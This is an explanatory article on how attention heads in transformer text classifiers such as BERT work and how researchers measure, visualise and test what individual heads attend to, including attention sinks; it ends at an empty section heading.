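# What attention heads in text classifiers attend to, and whether their roles carry over to other tasks

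## What is an attention head, and what does it do in a text classifier?

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into fixed categories, such as spam or not spam, favourable or unfavourable film reviews, or news stories about sport or politics. Many classifiers today are transformers, a type of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) for machine translation.

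Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information from one word to another. For each word of the input, a head computes a set of weights over all the words. Anyone with access to the model can print these weights as a table, called the head's attention map. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether the weights explain a model's decisions, although the map looks like a record of what influenced the model's output. Vaswani and colleagues noted that different heads seemed to have learned different tasks, some of them related to grammar and meaning.

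### From text to vectors

A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and puts a special classification token, [CLS], at the start of every input.

Each token has a vector, a list of numbers (768 in the base version of BERT). At the start, the vector encodes the token's identity, its position in the input and, if the input consists of two texts, which text the token belongs to. The layers of the network then revise the vector. Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. A token's vector can therefore gain information about other tokens only through attention heads.

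Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the vector is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. This is only roughly true of BERT, which rescales the vector after every addition, as the original transformer does. Elhage and colleagues leave that step out of their simplified models.

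### One head, step by step

To pass information to a token i, which has the vector xᵢ, the head uses four matrices of learned numbers, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, as follows.

1. It multiplies xᵢ by W_Q to get a query qᵢ. It multiplies the vector of every token j, including i itself, by W_K to get a key kⱼ and by W_V to get a value vⱼ. In BERT-base each of these has 64 numbers.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key (multiply the two lists number by number, then add up) and divides by √d, where d is the length of the query. The result is token j's score.
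3. It applies the softmax function to the scores: raise e to the power of each score, then divide by the total. The results are the attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.
4. It adds up the values, each multiplied by its token's weight.
5. It multiplies this sum by W_O, which turns 64 numbers back into 768, and adds the result to the residual stream of token i.

In symbols:

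αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ / √d)

output for token i = W_O Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Vaswani and colleagues divide by √d to keep the scores from getting too large. If the numbers in a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With d = 64, scores would typically differ from zero by about 8, and a token whose score is 8 higher than another's would get roughly 3,000 times the weight. The softmax would then respond so little to small changes in the scores that the head could hardly learn. Dividing by √d brings the typical size of a score back to about 1.

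*Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a mathematical monograph, describes the query as what a position seeks and the key as what a position offers. The metaphor is useful as long as it isn't taken literally. Training adjusts all four matrices together to reduce errors at the model's output, and it doesn't require a query to correspond to a search that a person would recognise.

BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads, which produce 144 attention maps for every input. Heads in the same layer work independently of each other, so it makes sense to ask what a single head contributes. This independence is hard to see in the original description of the transformer, which concatenates the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that the same calculation amounts to multiplying each head's result by its own slice of that matrix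 and adding up the outputs.

Elhage and colleagues also separate two functions within the head. W_Q and W_K appear only in the formula for the attention weights, so they determine which tokens get weight. W_V and W_O, which appear only outside that formula, determine what the head passes on from those tokens. To illustrate the split, Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model once to record every attention weight, then running it again with those weights frozen. In the attention-only models they study, the second run is a linear function of the input tokens because the weights are already fixed. An attention map shows only these weights, so two heads with identical maps can write opposite things into the residual stream.

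### An example: "not a good film"

Suppose a head in a sentiment classifier is gathering information for [CLS] from the input "[CLS] not a good film". All the numbers here are invented, and the scores already include the division by √d. To keep the values simple, the table gives one number per token: how far the token's value, after multiplication by W_O, points along a direction in the residual stream that stands for "positive". (BERT would also put a separator token, [SEP], at the end, and many of its heads give that token a great deal of weight. The example leaves it out.)

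| Token | Score | Attention weight | Value on "positive" | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| not | 2 | 0.23 | −4 | −0.92 |
| a | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| good | 3 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 |
| film | 1 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

Without rounding, the last column adds up to about −0.29, so the head pushes [CLS] towards "negative", although "good" receives more than half of the attention. Someone who saw only the attention map would correctly say that the head picks out "good", but would probably also guess, wrongly, that it makes the review look favourable. The score of "good" is one higher than that of "not", so its weight is e, or about 2.7, times as large. But the value of "not" is four times as large in magnitude as that of "good", so "not" has more effect on the sum. Lowering the score of "not" from 2 to 1 would change the output to +0.33.

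Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, write out the same sum for a small classifier with a single attention layer. They give each token a polarity score, which measures how strongly it pulls towards one category or the other. The text's score is the sum of these polarity scores, each multiplied by its token's attention weight, and the sign of the sum determines the category.

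In very simple models, training tends to give strongly polar words the most attention. In Sun and Lu's analysis, words that occur mainly in one category end up with both large polarity scores and large attention scores, provided the scaling factor (the counterpart of √d) is well chosen. If it is too large, positive and negative words can get attention scores of opposite sign, and then half of the words that indicate a category receive little weight.

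Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, prove a related result for a one-layer classifier that uses the classification token's vector as the query. A single training step moves each word's vector along the output direction, in proportion to how much more often the word occurs in positive texts than in negative ones. If further training of the classification token's vector settles on a direction, that direction must select every predictive word. However, the theorem assumes that each text contains exactly one word that occurs with only one label, and that all its other words are neutral. "Not a good film" doesn't fit this assumption, because "not" and "good" both occur in positive and negative reviews, and here they suggest opposite labels.

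### Three kinds of classifier

The oldest relevant design is a recurrent network with an attention layer on top. A recurrent network processes the text word by word, updating a running state. A bidirectional one does this from both ends, so its vector for each word also holds information about the neighbouring words. The attention layer then weights these vectors and adds them up, and an output layer turns the sum into a category.

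Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, built a two-level version that combines words into sentence vectors and sentences into a document vector. Their query is one learned vector that stays the same for every text, which they compare to the fixed question of which word is informative. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, the network reached 68.2% accuracy, a modest gain over the 67.0% from plain averaging. The weights still depended on context. "Good" mostly got low weights in one-star reviews and higher weights as the rating rose, and "bad" showed the reverse. People still build such networks, for example the game review classifier in *Enhancing Game Review Sentiment Classification on Steam Platform with Attention-Based BiLSTM* (2026).

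An encoder such as BERT has attention in every layer. Devlin and colleagues first trained BERT on unlabelled text by hiding 15% of the tokens and having the model predict them from the words on both sides. To make a classifier, they feed the final vector of [CLS] into a new output layer and continue training on labelled examples. For two categories, the new layer adds only 1,536 weights to BERT-base's 110 million parameters, but fine-tuning changes all of the parameters. *MaxPoolBERT* (2025) points out that the [CLS] vector has to carry everything about the text that the classification needs. Devlin and colleagues note that this vector is not a meaningful representation of the sentence before fine-tuning, so what [CLS] attends to in an untuned BERT is poor evidence of how a classifier built from it will decide. In the classifier's last layer, heads can affect the category only through what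 they add to the [CLS] vector, because the output layer ignores the final vectors of all the other tokens.

The newest option is to use a generative model, the kind behind chatbots, to produce a label. The user puts the text and a question into a prompt, and the model predicts the next token, which might be "positive" or "negative". This needs no classification token or new output layer, because the prediction comes from the vector of the last token in the prompt. Heads in these models can't attend to later tokens, because the model sets the scores of those tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. In "not a good film", the vector of "good" can take in information from "not", but the vector of "not" can't take in information from "good".

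Smaller classifiers remain useful because they are faster and cheaper to run than generative models. Roitman (2026) reports in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* that a generative model typically takes half a second to five seconds per decision, compared with 10 to 70 milliseconds for specialised models on comparable hardware, and can cost 40 to 400 times as much.

### Why one attention layer is easier to read

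Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that the recurrent classifiers in the dispute over attention contain only one attention mechanism. For a text of 128 tokens, that mechanism computes 128 weights, and the output layer receives only the resulting weighted sum. BERT-base computes about 2.4 million attention weights for an input of the same length. Its residual stream also carries information past the heads, and its feed-forward networks transform that information between attention steps.

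Even a single attention map is less transparent than it looks, because the weights apply to vectors, and a vector may already hold information from several words when it reaches the attention layer. Bastings and Filippova make this objection in general terms, and two experiments support it. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, measured how well attention weights agree with the change in the prediction when one word is left out. Agreement was much stronger on average when the layer below processed each word separately than when it was a recurrent network. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, compared attention maps with the words that human annotators had highlighted. They put one, three or five recurrent layers beneath a single attention layer, and with more layers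 the maps matched the annotators' choices less well, even as classification improved. After preliminary tests on BERT-like models, they had little hope of finding any one head or layer whose map a reader would accept as an explanation.

To see the effect of depth in the invented example, suppose an earlier layer has already copied the negation into the vector of "good", so that the value of "good" is now −1 and the value of "not" is 0. If the scores stay the same, so does the map. But the output changes from −0.29 to −0.62, and all of it comes from the token "good", whose vector now includes the negation.

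The map shows which tokens a head attends to, but finding out what the head passes on requires examining the values and the output matrix. Even these don't show how the result affects the prediction, because the −0.29 is only one addition to the vector of [CLS]. Another head in the same layer might add +0.5 along the same direction and make the total positive, and a later layer might cancel both. The output layer might not use that direction at all. For example, in a BERT fine-tuned to sort reviews by film genre, the head could still write −0.29 on "positive" without affecting the category. Testing whether the head has an effect requires changing its output and seeing whether the prediction changes.

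## How do you find out which words a head attends to?

A single attention map covers only one text, so to learn which words a head usually attends to, a researcher needs many texts and a comparison with chance. The basic procedure has four steps.

1. Choose the receiving token, the one for which the head gathers information. In a classifier this is usually [CLS]. The main alternative is to average over all tokens.
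2. Run the classifier on a whole test set and record the head's weights for every text.
3. Sort the tokens that receive attention into groups. A group can be a single word, a word class such as nouns, or a lexicon entry such as "negative emotion".
4. Add up the attention that each group receives, and compare it with what the group would receive if the head spread its attention evenly.

A single attention map is weak evidence of what a head attends to, because some token nearly always gets the most weight. BERT-base also produces 144 maps for each review, one per head, so a reader who expects a particular word to matter will probably find a map that highlights it.

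Patterns that recur across many texts can mislead too. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) studied GPT-2 small, an early generative model with 144 heads. In one head, 42% of the attention connected grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject, and no other head scored higher. But this head just attends to the previous token, and neighbouring tokens in the Wikipedia sentences they used have a 42% chance of being grammatically related. Vig and Belinkov could tell because they also measured how much each head's weights vary from text to text. On a scale from 0 to 1, this head scored 0.004, so its attention hardly depends on the words.

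### Choosing the receiving token

The natural place to start is [CLS] in the last layer, because the classifier computes the category from that vector. *Attention Flows* (DeRose, Wang and Berger, 2020) starts there and traces attention backwards through the layers. In earlier layers, looking only at [CLS] can miss a lot. For example, a head in layer 5 might add the negation to the vector of "good", and [CLS] might get it from there in layer 12.

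Averaging over all tokens would catch the head in layer 5, but it counts tokens that have no effect on the category as much as those that do. In *Exploring Neural Language Models via Analysis of Local and Global Self-Attention Spaces*, Škrlj, Sheehan and colleagues (2021) use a third option, the attention weight each token gives itself. Their tool, AttViz, averages these weights over a dataset, lists the highest-scoring words and draws a word cloud for each head. In BERT classifiers for news topics, insults and hate speech, the top words were often not keywords. This result is hard to interpret because a token's attention to itself shows how much of its own information the head passes back to it, not what [CLS] or any other token takes from it.

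The choice of receiving token can change which heads a study finds. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) ranked the heads of a model that answers questions about images by how much attention they gave to the relevant part of the image. They repeated the ranking with different receiving tokens, question types and image collections. Two random halves of the same data agreed on 96 to 99 of the top 100 heads. A median of 84 heads stayed in the top 100 when the image collection changed, but only 49 did when the receiving token changed. The study measured attention to image regions rather than words, but its score averages attention weights in the same way as the scores for text. The claim that a head attends to negations is therefore incomplete without the receiving token.

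### From weights to a ratio

A head's attention share on a group of words G is the part of its total attention that goes to tokens in G:

S(G) = Σ αᵢⱼ over all tokens j in G / Σ αᵢⱼ over all tokens j

Both sums also run over all texts and all chosen receiving tokens i. Vig and Belinkov used this formula for parts of speech. Nouns received 43% of the attention of one head in GPT-2 small, compared with an average of 21% over all heads. The head is therefore unusual compared with the model's other heads, but whether it attends to nouns more than expected by chance also depends on how common nouns are in the texts.

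For that, the share has to be divided by U(G), the share G would get under uniform attention:

R(G) = S(G) / U(G)

If a group makes up 5% of the tokens and receives 20% of the attention, the ratio is 20/5 = 4, so the head attends to these words four times as much as it would by chance. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 means the head attends to the group less than it would by chance. In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) use a version of this ratio that they call sieve bias. For each text, they divide the average attention weight of the tokens in the group by the average for all tokens.

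The calculation of U(G) depends on the model and on which tokens count as receivers. In BERT, if all tokens count, U(G) is the proportion of test-set tokens that belong to the group. If only [CLS] counts, every text contributes equally regardless of length, so U(G) is the average of the group's proportions in the individual texts. In a generative model, tokens can't attend to later ones, so even uniform attention gives earlier tokens a larger share. In a text of four tokens, the first would get 52% of the total and the last 6%.

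Special tokens can change the result more than any of this. Vig and Belinkov found that 57% of attention in GPT-2 small went to the first token of the sentence, and they excluded that token because others seemed to attend to it by default. Suppose a head in a classifier gives 60% of its attention to [SEP] and 8% to negative words, which make up 5% of the tokens. With [SEP] included, negative words' share of attention is 1.6 times their share of tokens. Without it, they receive 20% of the remaining attention, and the ratio rises to about 4. Both ratios are correct, but the second describes only the 40% of attention that doesn't go to [SEP]. Words that the model splits into pieces also need a rule. Vig and Belinkov gave every piece the word class of the whole word.

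There is no agreed threshold for calling a head specialised. Pande and colleagues require a ratio above 3, while *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), which sorts heads by patterns such as attending to the previous token, requires 30 on a similar measure. Neither threshold suits every text or group. The ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the group's proportion of the tokens, so if a group makes up 40% of the text, the ratio is at most 2.5, which is below Pande and colleagues' threshold. With a single target token in a 20-token review, the measure in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* can't exceed 19, so no head could reach 30.

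Averages also hide how much a head's scores vary from text to text. Pande and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base for four tasks, one of them sentiment, and computed the ratio for each head and each role on 1,000 texts per task. A role is a type of target, such as nearby tokens or grammatically related ones. The scores were often skewed, and one head averaged more than 3 only because a few texts had very high scores. They therefore gave a head a role only if a statistical test showed that its mean was above 3. Testing against 1 would have been too lenient, since with 1,000 texts even a small preference can be statistically significant. But 3 isn't very demanding either, because the average score over all heads and roles was about 2.8.

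### Tabulating heads against word groups

The results fit in a table with one row per head and one column per group. In this invented example for a news classifier, each cell gives the share of attention from [CLS], followed by the ratio of that share to chance.

| Head | Sport words (5% of tokens) | Business words (4%) | All nouns (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10, head 3 | 20% (4.0) | 4% (1.0) | 40% (1.6) |
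| Layer 10, head 8 | 15% (3.0) | 12% (3.0) | 50% (2.0) |
| Layer 11, head 1 | 5% (1.0) | 4% (1.0) | 25% (1.0) |

The largest shares are all in the noun column, but only because nouns are common. The ratios show that head 3 in layer 10 favours sport words, while head 8 favours sport and business words equally. The noun column also serves as a control. If all the sport words were nouns and head 3 favoured nouns regardless of topic, sport words would get 1.6 times their 5%, or 8% of the attention. They get 20%, so a preference for nouns can't be the whole explanation.

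A researcher can also make a separate table for each category of text, to see whether the head behaves differently in sport and business stories. U(G) then has to come from the same texts as the shares, because sport words are much more common in sport stories and even a head with no preference would give them more attention there.

### 7,200 chances to be wrong

With 144 heads and 50 word groups, the table has 7,200 cells. If no head had any real preference, testing each cell at the 1% level would still produce about 72 false positives. These come in clusters because word groups overlap and some heads resemble each other, though the expected number stays the same. Several heads can therefore seem to favour emotional words by chance, and their agreement looks like stronger evidence than it is.

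One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here it would require a p-value below about 0.0000014. Another is to select candidates on one part of the data and test them on a different part. Fewer than one of 72 false positives would be expected to pass the 1% test a second time. The second part also gives a fairer estimate of the ratio, because cells stand out in a large table partly by luck. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) took this precaution in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* They chose the most useful head in each layer of BERT using 5,000 examples set aside from the training data, then measured its performance on other data.

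When you pick the best of many heads, luck can account for part of its apparent preference. In *BERTology Meets Biology*, Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020) studied a BERT that reads proteins as sentences, with amino acids as the words. For each amino acid, they looked for the head with the largest share of its attention there, counting only weights above 0.3. Alanine makes up 7.9% of the sequences, and the best of the 144 heads had a share of 25.5%. When they shuffled the weights at random, which destroys any real preference, the best head still had a share of 12.1%, so that is the figure to compare with the real result. Most amino acids passed this check easily, but for glutamine the best shuffled head had a larger share than the best real one.

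Untrained networks are another useful control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging experiment in which a standard analysis found "responses" to photographs in a dead fish. The paper reports a similar result for an untrained BERT with random weights. When the network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, several components of its internal vectors correlated with the reviews' sentiment at the 5% level. These correlations were no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests. The paper also warns of harder cases, in which an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a randomised network.

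For attention shares, though, an untrained network is a weak baseline because its attention weights are nearly uniform. Vig and colleagues dropped this control because none of the weights exceeded 0.3. Shuffled weights are a stricter test. The best way to find out what the classifier learned from its labelled examples is to compare the head with itself before fine-tuning, since a preference it already had can't have come from the labels.

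### Looking at examples with HeadVis

With word groups, researchers can find only the preferences they thought to test for. To get new ideas about what a head does, they look at examples. Vig and Belinkov ranked sentences by the largest attention weight a head gave in each and found, for instance, a head that attends from a comma to the place name before it. They also noticed that most heads responded to several types of pattern.

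In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present an interactive tool from Anthropic that develops this approach for large generative models. They applied it to the company's Claude Haiku 3.5 model. A typical investigation goes as follows.

1. A scatter plot shows all heads, arranged by measures such as their layer or how strongly they follow repeated text. The user picks a head with an extreme value. This works only for behaviour that a measure captures. The score for repeated text, for example, requires exact matches and misses heads that match on meaning.
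2. The tool shows texts from a large dataset, grouped by the head's maximum weight in each, and lists the tokens that give and receive the most attention on average.
3. The user types in new sentences to test a guess. Changing one word at a time shows what the head responds to.
4. For any pair of tokens, the tool breaks down the attention score into contributions from pairs of features.

The last step uses the fact that the score is a product of two vectors. HeadVis relies on a dictionary of 10 million features, which come from a relative of the sparse autoencoder, a tool that learns to split a model's internal vectors into many features, few of them active at once. It describes the receiving token's vector approximately as a sum of features fₘ with strengths aₘ, and the attended token's vector as a sum of features gₙ with strengths bₙ. The score is then roughly

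Σₘ Σₙ aₘ bₙ (W_Q fₘ)·(W_K gₙ) / √d

Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. In "not a good film", "good" had a score of 3. Suppose its vector contains two features, "praise" with strength 2 and "adjective" with strength 1, and [CLS] contains a single feature with strength 1. If that feature's product with "praise" is 1.2 and its product with "adjective" is 0.6, "praise" contributes 2.4 to the score and "adjective" contributes 0.6. The head is mainly responding to praise, and you couldn't tell this from the attention map alone. This method helped Luger and colleagues identify a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that matches rhyming lines in poems.

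HeadVis can do the same for the head's output by pairing features of the attended token with features that the head writes. However, an attribution explains only one attention weight in one text, and a rule that fits a dozen examples may fail on others. The examples with the highest weights are also the least typical.

The open-source release contains the interface but not the programs that compute the weights and attributions, so anyone using it on a text classifier has to supply those. It also leaves out the box for typing in sentences. This matters little for a small classifier, because a short script can print the weights for "not a good film" and "quite a good film" side by side.

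### Descriptions written by a language model

Looking through examples for 144 heads takes a long time, and larger models have many more heads. A language model can do some of this work. OpenAI wrote an attention-head explainer that produces short descriptions of the form "attends to X from Y", and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, publishes examples of its output. Many of these examples describe single features rather than whole heads, but in the same format. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, describes a less direct method: take a neuron that predicts a particular token, find prompts that activate it strongly, determine which heads cause the activation, and then generate explanations for those heads.

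The feature descriptions on Neuronpedia need testing because the same text can fit more than one description. One description, written by GPT-4o, is 'attends to the token "iPhone" from the token "Android"', and the text shown with it is a sentence by someone who prefers their iPhone. The description might be right, but the pattern could equally involve phones, brands or any two things being compared. For another feature, two language models were given a passage about a rating agency and India. One model's description mentioned sovereign credit ratings, and the other's mentioned the organisations that issue ratings.

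Some descriptions can be rejected without a test. In a generative model, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Several descriptions have the beginning-of-sequence token attending to itself, which is true of every head. Others have it attending to names or list items later in the text, which is impossible.

A description that survives this check should predict the weights on texts its author didn't see. You can test this by giving a second model the description and some new texts, asking it which tokens will receive attention, and comparing its answers with the real weights. The texts should include cases where the description implies little attention, because "attends to nouns" will seem to fit almost any head if every example shows attention to nouns. Descriptions of other heads can serve as a baseline. For the iPhone example, "My Nokia is older than my Android" would be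 a good test, because a head that attends specifically to the token "iPhone" should have no match there. Luger and colleagues suggest checking a head's description against every example in the dataset, using a grader model to flag those that don't fit. For the heads they found hardest to interpret, they didn't have a description precise enough to check.

### Changing a head's output

Everything so far establishes only where a head attends. To test whether the head affects the category, researchers intervene in the model.

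**Zero ablation** replaces the head's output with zeros. Michel and colleagues multiply each head's output by a variable that is normally 1, and set it to 0 for the head they want to remove. In "not a good film", the head adds −0.29 along the "positive" direction, so removing it raises the sum by 0.29.

**Mean ablation** replaces the head's output with its average over a dataset. Kadem and Zheng (2026) explain in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that this reduces the risk of creating internal values that never occur in normal operation, which could make the model fail for reasons unrelated to the head's role. The two methods can give very different results. For example, if the head's average output is −0.25, mean ablation changes the sum by only 0.04, because it removes only the part of the output specific to this text.

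**Silencing all heads but one** shows what a single head can do without the others. Michel and colleagues do this within one layer and leave the rest of the model intact. *Single-Nodal Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in NLP Models* (2026) isolates heads at the output of a small BERT by blocking all 768 inputs to its final classifier except the 64 attributed to one head. In a standard BERT this wouldn't isolate a head cleanly, because W_O spreads each head's result over all 768 numbers.

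**Activation patching** replaces a head's output on one text with its output on another. A researcher runs the model on "quite a good film", saves the head's output, and inserts it while the model processes "not a good film". If the prediction moves towards "positive", the head carries information that distinguishes the two reviews. The inserted values are ones the head produces on real text, but the result depends on the choice of texts. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that in GPT-J, a generative model with 448 heads, patching 17 heads at the last token had 80% of the effect of patching all of them.

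Interventions need controls as much as attention shares do. Kadir and Sonntag compared the sets of 100 heads they selected with random sets from the same layers. When they forced heads to attend to a particular part of the image, the random sets' scores ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, and none of the selected sets did significantly better. They found that two earlier studies had used only one random set for comparison. With a range this wide, such a comparison could have come out almost any way. Blocking the heads' attention to the image gave a clearer result. On the main model they tested, the answers depended on heads selected by their attention from the words of the question. Heads selected by their attention from the last token of the prompt attended to the image just as much, but blocking that attention made no more difference than blocking it in random heads.

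## Which attention patterns appear whatever the task?

Most attention maps in a BERT classifier have one of a few simple shapes, which recur whether the model sorts film reviews or detects paraphrases. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on seven tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English-language tests, and found five types of map.

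- **Vertical:** nearly all tokens attend to the same one or two tokens, mostly [CLS] and [SEP], which produces vertical stripes.
- **Diagonal:** each token attends to the one before or after it.
- **Vertical and diagonal:** a mixture of the two.
- **Block:** when the input has two sentences, tokens attend to their own sentence.
- **Heterogeneous:** the map varies with the text and has no fixed structure.

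Kovaleva and colleagues labelled about 400 attention maps by hand, trained an image classifier on them, and used it to sort the maps from up to 1,000 texts per task. The heterogeneous share ranged from 32% on MRPC, which tests whether two sentences are paraphrases, to 61% on QQP, which tests whether two questions are duplicates, so the other four types made up 39% to 68%. Kovaleva and colleagues treat the heterogeneous share as an upper limit on the heads that could track grammar or meaning. This assumes that diagonal maps carry no grammatical information, which is doubtful because neighbouring words are often related.

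### Neighbouring words and grammar

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) measured the same kinds of pattern in BERT before any fine-tuning, using 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next token. A classifier built from BERT starts with these heads. Like the previous-token head in GPT-2 small, they can seem to track grammar when they only track position.

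Some heads do follow grammar, though. Clark and colleagues tested each head as a parser without training it to parse. For each word in a set of *Wall Street Journal* articles, they took the word the head attended to most, ignoring [CLS] and [SEP], as the prediction of its grammatical partner. They compared these predictions with human annotations. Their baseline always picked the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word or the one two places back, using the distance that worked best for each grammatical relation.

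| Relation | Best single head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Article or other determiner → its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object → its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary ("was praised") → its verb | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Preposition → its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject → its verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun modifying another noun → that noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

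Picking the best of 144 heads favours lucky ones, but luck can't explain a lead of more than 40 points. High scores can still mislead, since the best head's 70.4% for nouns that modify other nouns is no better than always guessing the next word. No single head was a good parser overall. When Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier on the attention weights of all the heads together with standard word vectors, it found the right partner for 77% of words. Accuracy was only 30% with attention maps from a BERT whose layers had random weights, so the trained model's maps contain a good deal of learned grammar, spread over many heads.

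One head in layer 5 also linked mentions of the same person or thing. It picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, compared with 52% for matching the main word and 69% for a small rule-based system. So a fine-tuned classifier can contain heads that track grammar or reference even if tracking these doesn't help predict its labels.

### Heads with several roles

Pande and colleagues give a head a role only if its mean ratio is significantly above 3 (one-tailed test, significance level 0.05). They test each role separately, so a head can have more than one. The choice of significance level made little difference, because only 1.8% of the p-values fell between 0.05 and 0.95, but a threshold other than 3 could change which heads qualify.

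On average over four tasks, 73% of heads qualified as delimiter heads, which attend to [CLS] or [SEP], and only 9% had no role. In the model fine-tuned on QNLI, a task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question, one head qualified for eight of nine finer roles.

The head may not have done eight different things, because between 42% and 89% of the syntactic heads, depending on the task, were also local heads, which attend to tokens at most two places away. English verbs often come just before their objects, so a head that always attends to the previous token will also seem to track objects. The ratio corrects for how many tokens belong to a role but not for where they usually are. A fixed-distance baseline like Clark and colleagues' better separates grammar from position.

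### Broad attention and attention to the token itself

Some heads, especially in the first layer, spread their attention so widely that they usually give no word more than 10% of it. Clark and colleagues describe these heads' output as roughly a bag of vectors, a mixture of the words in the text. In an attention map from such a head, the top word's lead may mean very little. Before fine-tuning, [CLS] in BERT's last layer attends about as broadly as if it spread its attention evenly over 49 tokens.

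Clark and colleagues found that tokens attend little to themselves in most heads, but adding up attention maps from many texts can make this attention look stronger than it is. When Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025) added up maps in *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, the sums had a strong diagonal, because a token's attention to itself always falls there and small amounts accumulate. Attention to a particular word lands in a different cell in each text, so adding maps up by position exaggerates positional patterns and blurs the rest.

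### Attention to [SEP]

Clark and colleagues found that more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to [SEP]. Most of their passages had 128 tokens, two of which were [SEP], so attention spread evenly across tokens would have given [SEP] about 1.6%. Earlier layers attend more to [CLS], and the last layers attend more to full stops and commas.

This affects the attention map for [CLS] in the last layer, which someone studying a classifier is likely to look at first. In Kovaleva and colleagues' fine-tuned models, [CLS] in that layer attended most to [SEP] on four of the seven tasks, including sentiment, and to punctuation on the other three.

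Clark and colleagues suggest that attending to [SEP] is a way for a head to do nothing. For example, in the head that links objects to their verbs, words that aren't nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. Clark and colleagues doubt that [SEP] collects a summary of the text for other tokens to use, because it gives more than 90% of its attention to itself and the other [SEP], which leaves little for the words it would have to summarise.

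They also computed how much a small change in each attention weight would affect BERT's error at predicting hidden words. From layer 5 onwards, changing the weights on [SEP] had very little effect. One likely reason is that the value vectors of [SEP] are small. The test used BERT's original training task, so it is indirect evidence about any particular classifier.

### Why attention sinks form

Researchers now call tokens such as [SEP] attention sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of sinks and defines a sink as a token that receives disproportionate attention for the little information it carries. In generative models the sink is usually the first token, which often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads.

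The most common explanation starts from the softmax, which makes the weights add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to contribute can't give every token zero weight. In the invented example from the first section, spreading attention evenly over the five tokens of "[CLS] not a good film" would add −0.6 along the "positive" direction, about twice the head's effect when it was performing its usual function. If the input also has a [SEP] whose value is 0, and the head gives it 95% of its attention and each of the other tokens 1%, the head adds only −0.03.

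*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves a version of this idea for an artificial task. Each sequence starts with a marker that has no content, and one later token is a trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens up to that point, excluding the marker. At every other position, it must output zero. Ran-Milo proves that if a model with a single softmax attention layer does this with almost no error, it must put nearly all its attention weight on the marker at every position except the trigger.

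The proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose that at some position without a trigger, a noticeable share of the weight goes to ordinary tokens.
2. The output there must be almost zero, so the value matrix has to turn these tokens into almost nothing.
3. At the trigger, the model has to report the average of the same kinds of token. It can't, because the value matrix has erased the differences between them.

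The theorem for models with several layers is weaker. It guarantees a sink only at some position in at least one layer. Ran-Milo also constructs a solution without a sink for a different kind of attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to add up to 1. In experiments, models trained with softmax developed strong sinks, while models with the alternative didn't. The proofs are limited to this task and to models made only of attention layers, but heads in real models can behave similarly. Ran-Milo points to a head in Gemma 7B, a generative model from Google, that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token.

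Models that need a sink can produce it in different ways. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) uses interventions to trace the sink to three interacting parts of the model, but other models have sinks without one or another of these parts. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports that in Llama-2, the sink appears in the same layer where the first token's vector suddenly becomes much longer.

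The purpose of sinks is also disputed. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) contrasts two explanations, that heads use sinks to do nothing and that sinks store information for later use. In BERT, [SEP] attends almost entirely to itself and the other [SEP], which favours the first explanation.

### How newer models avoid sinks

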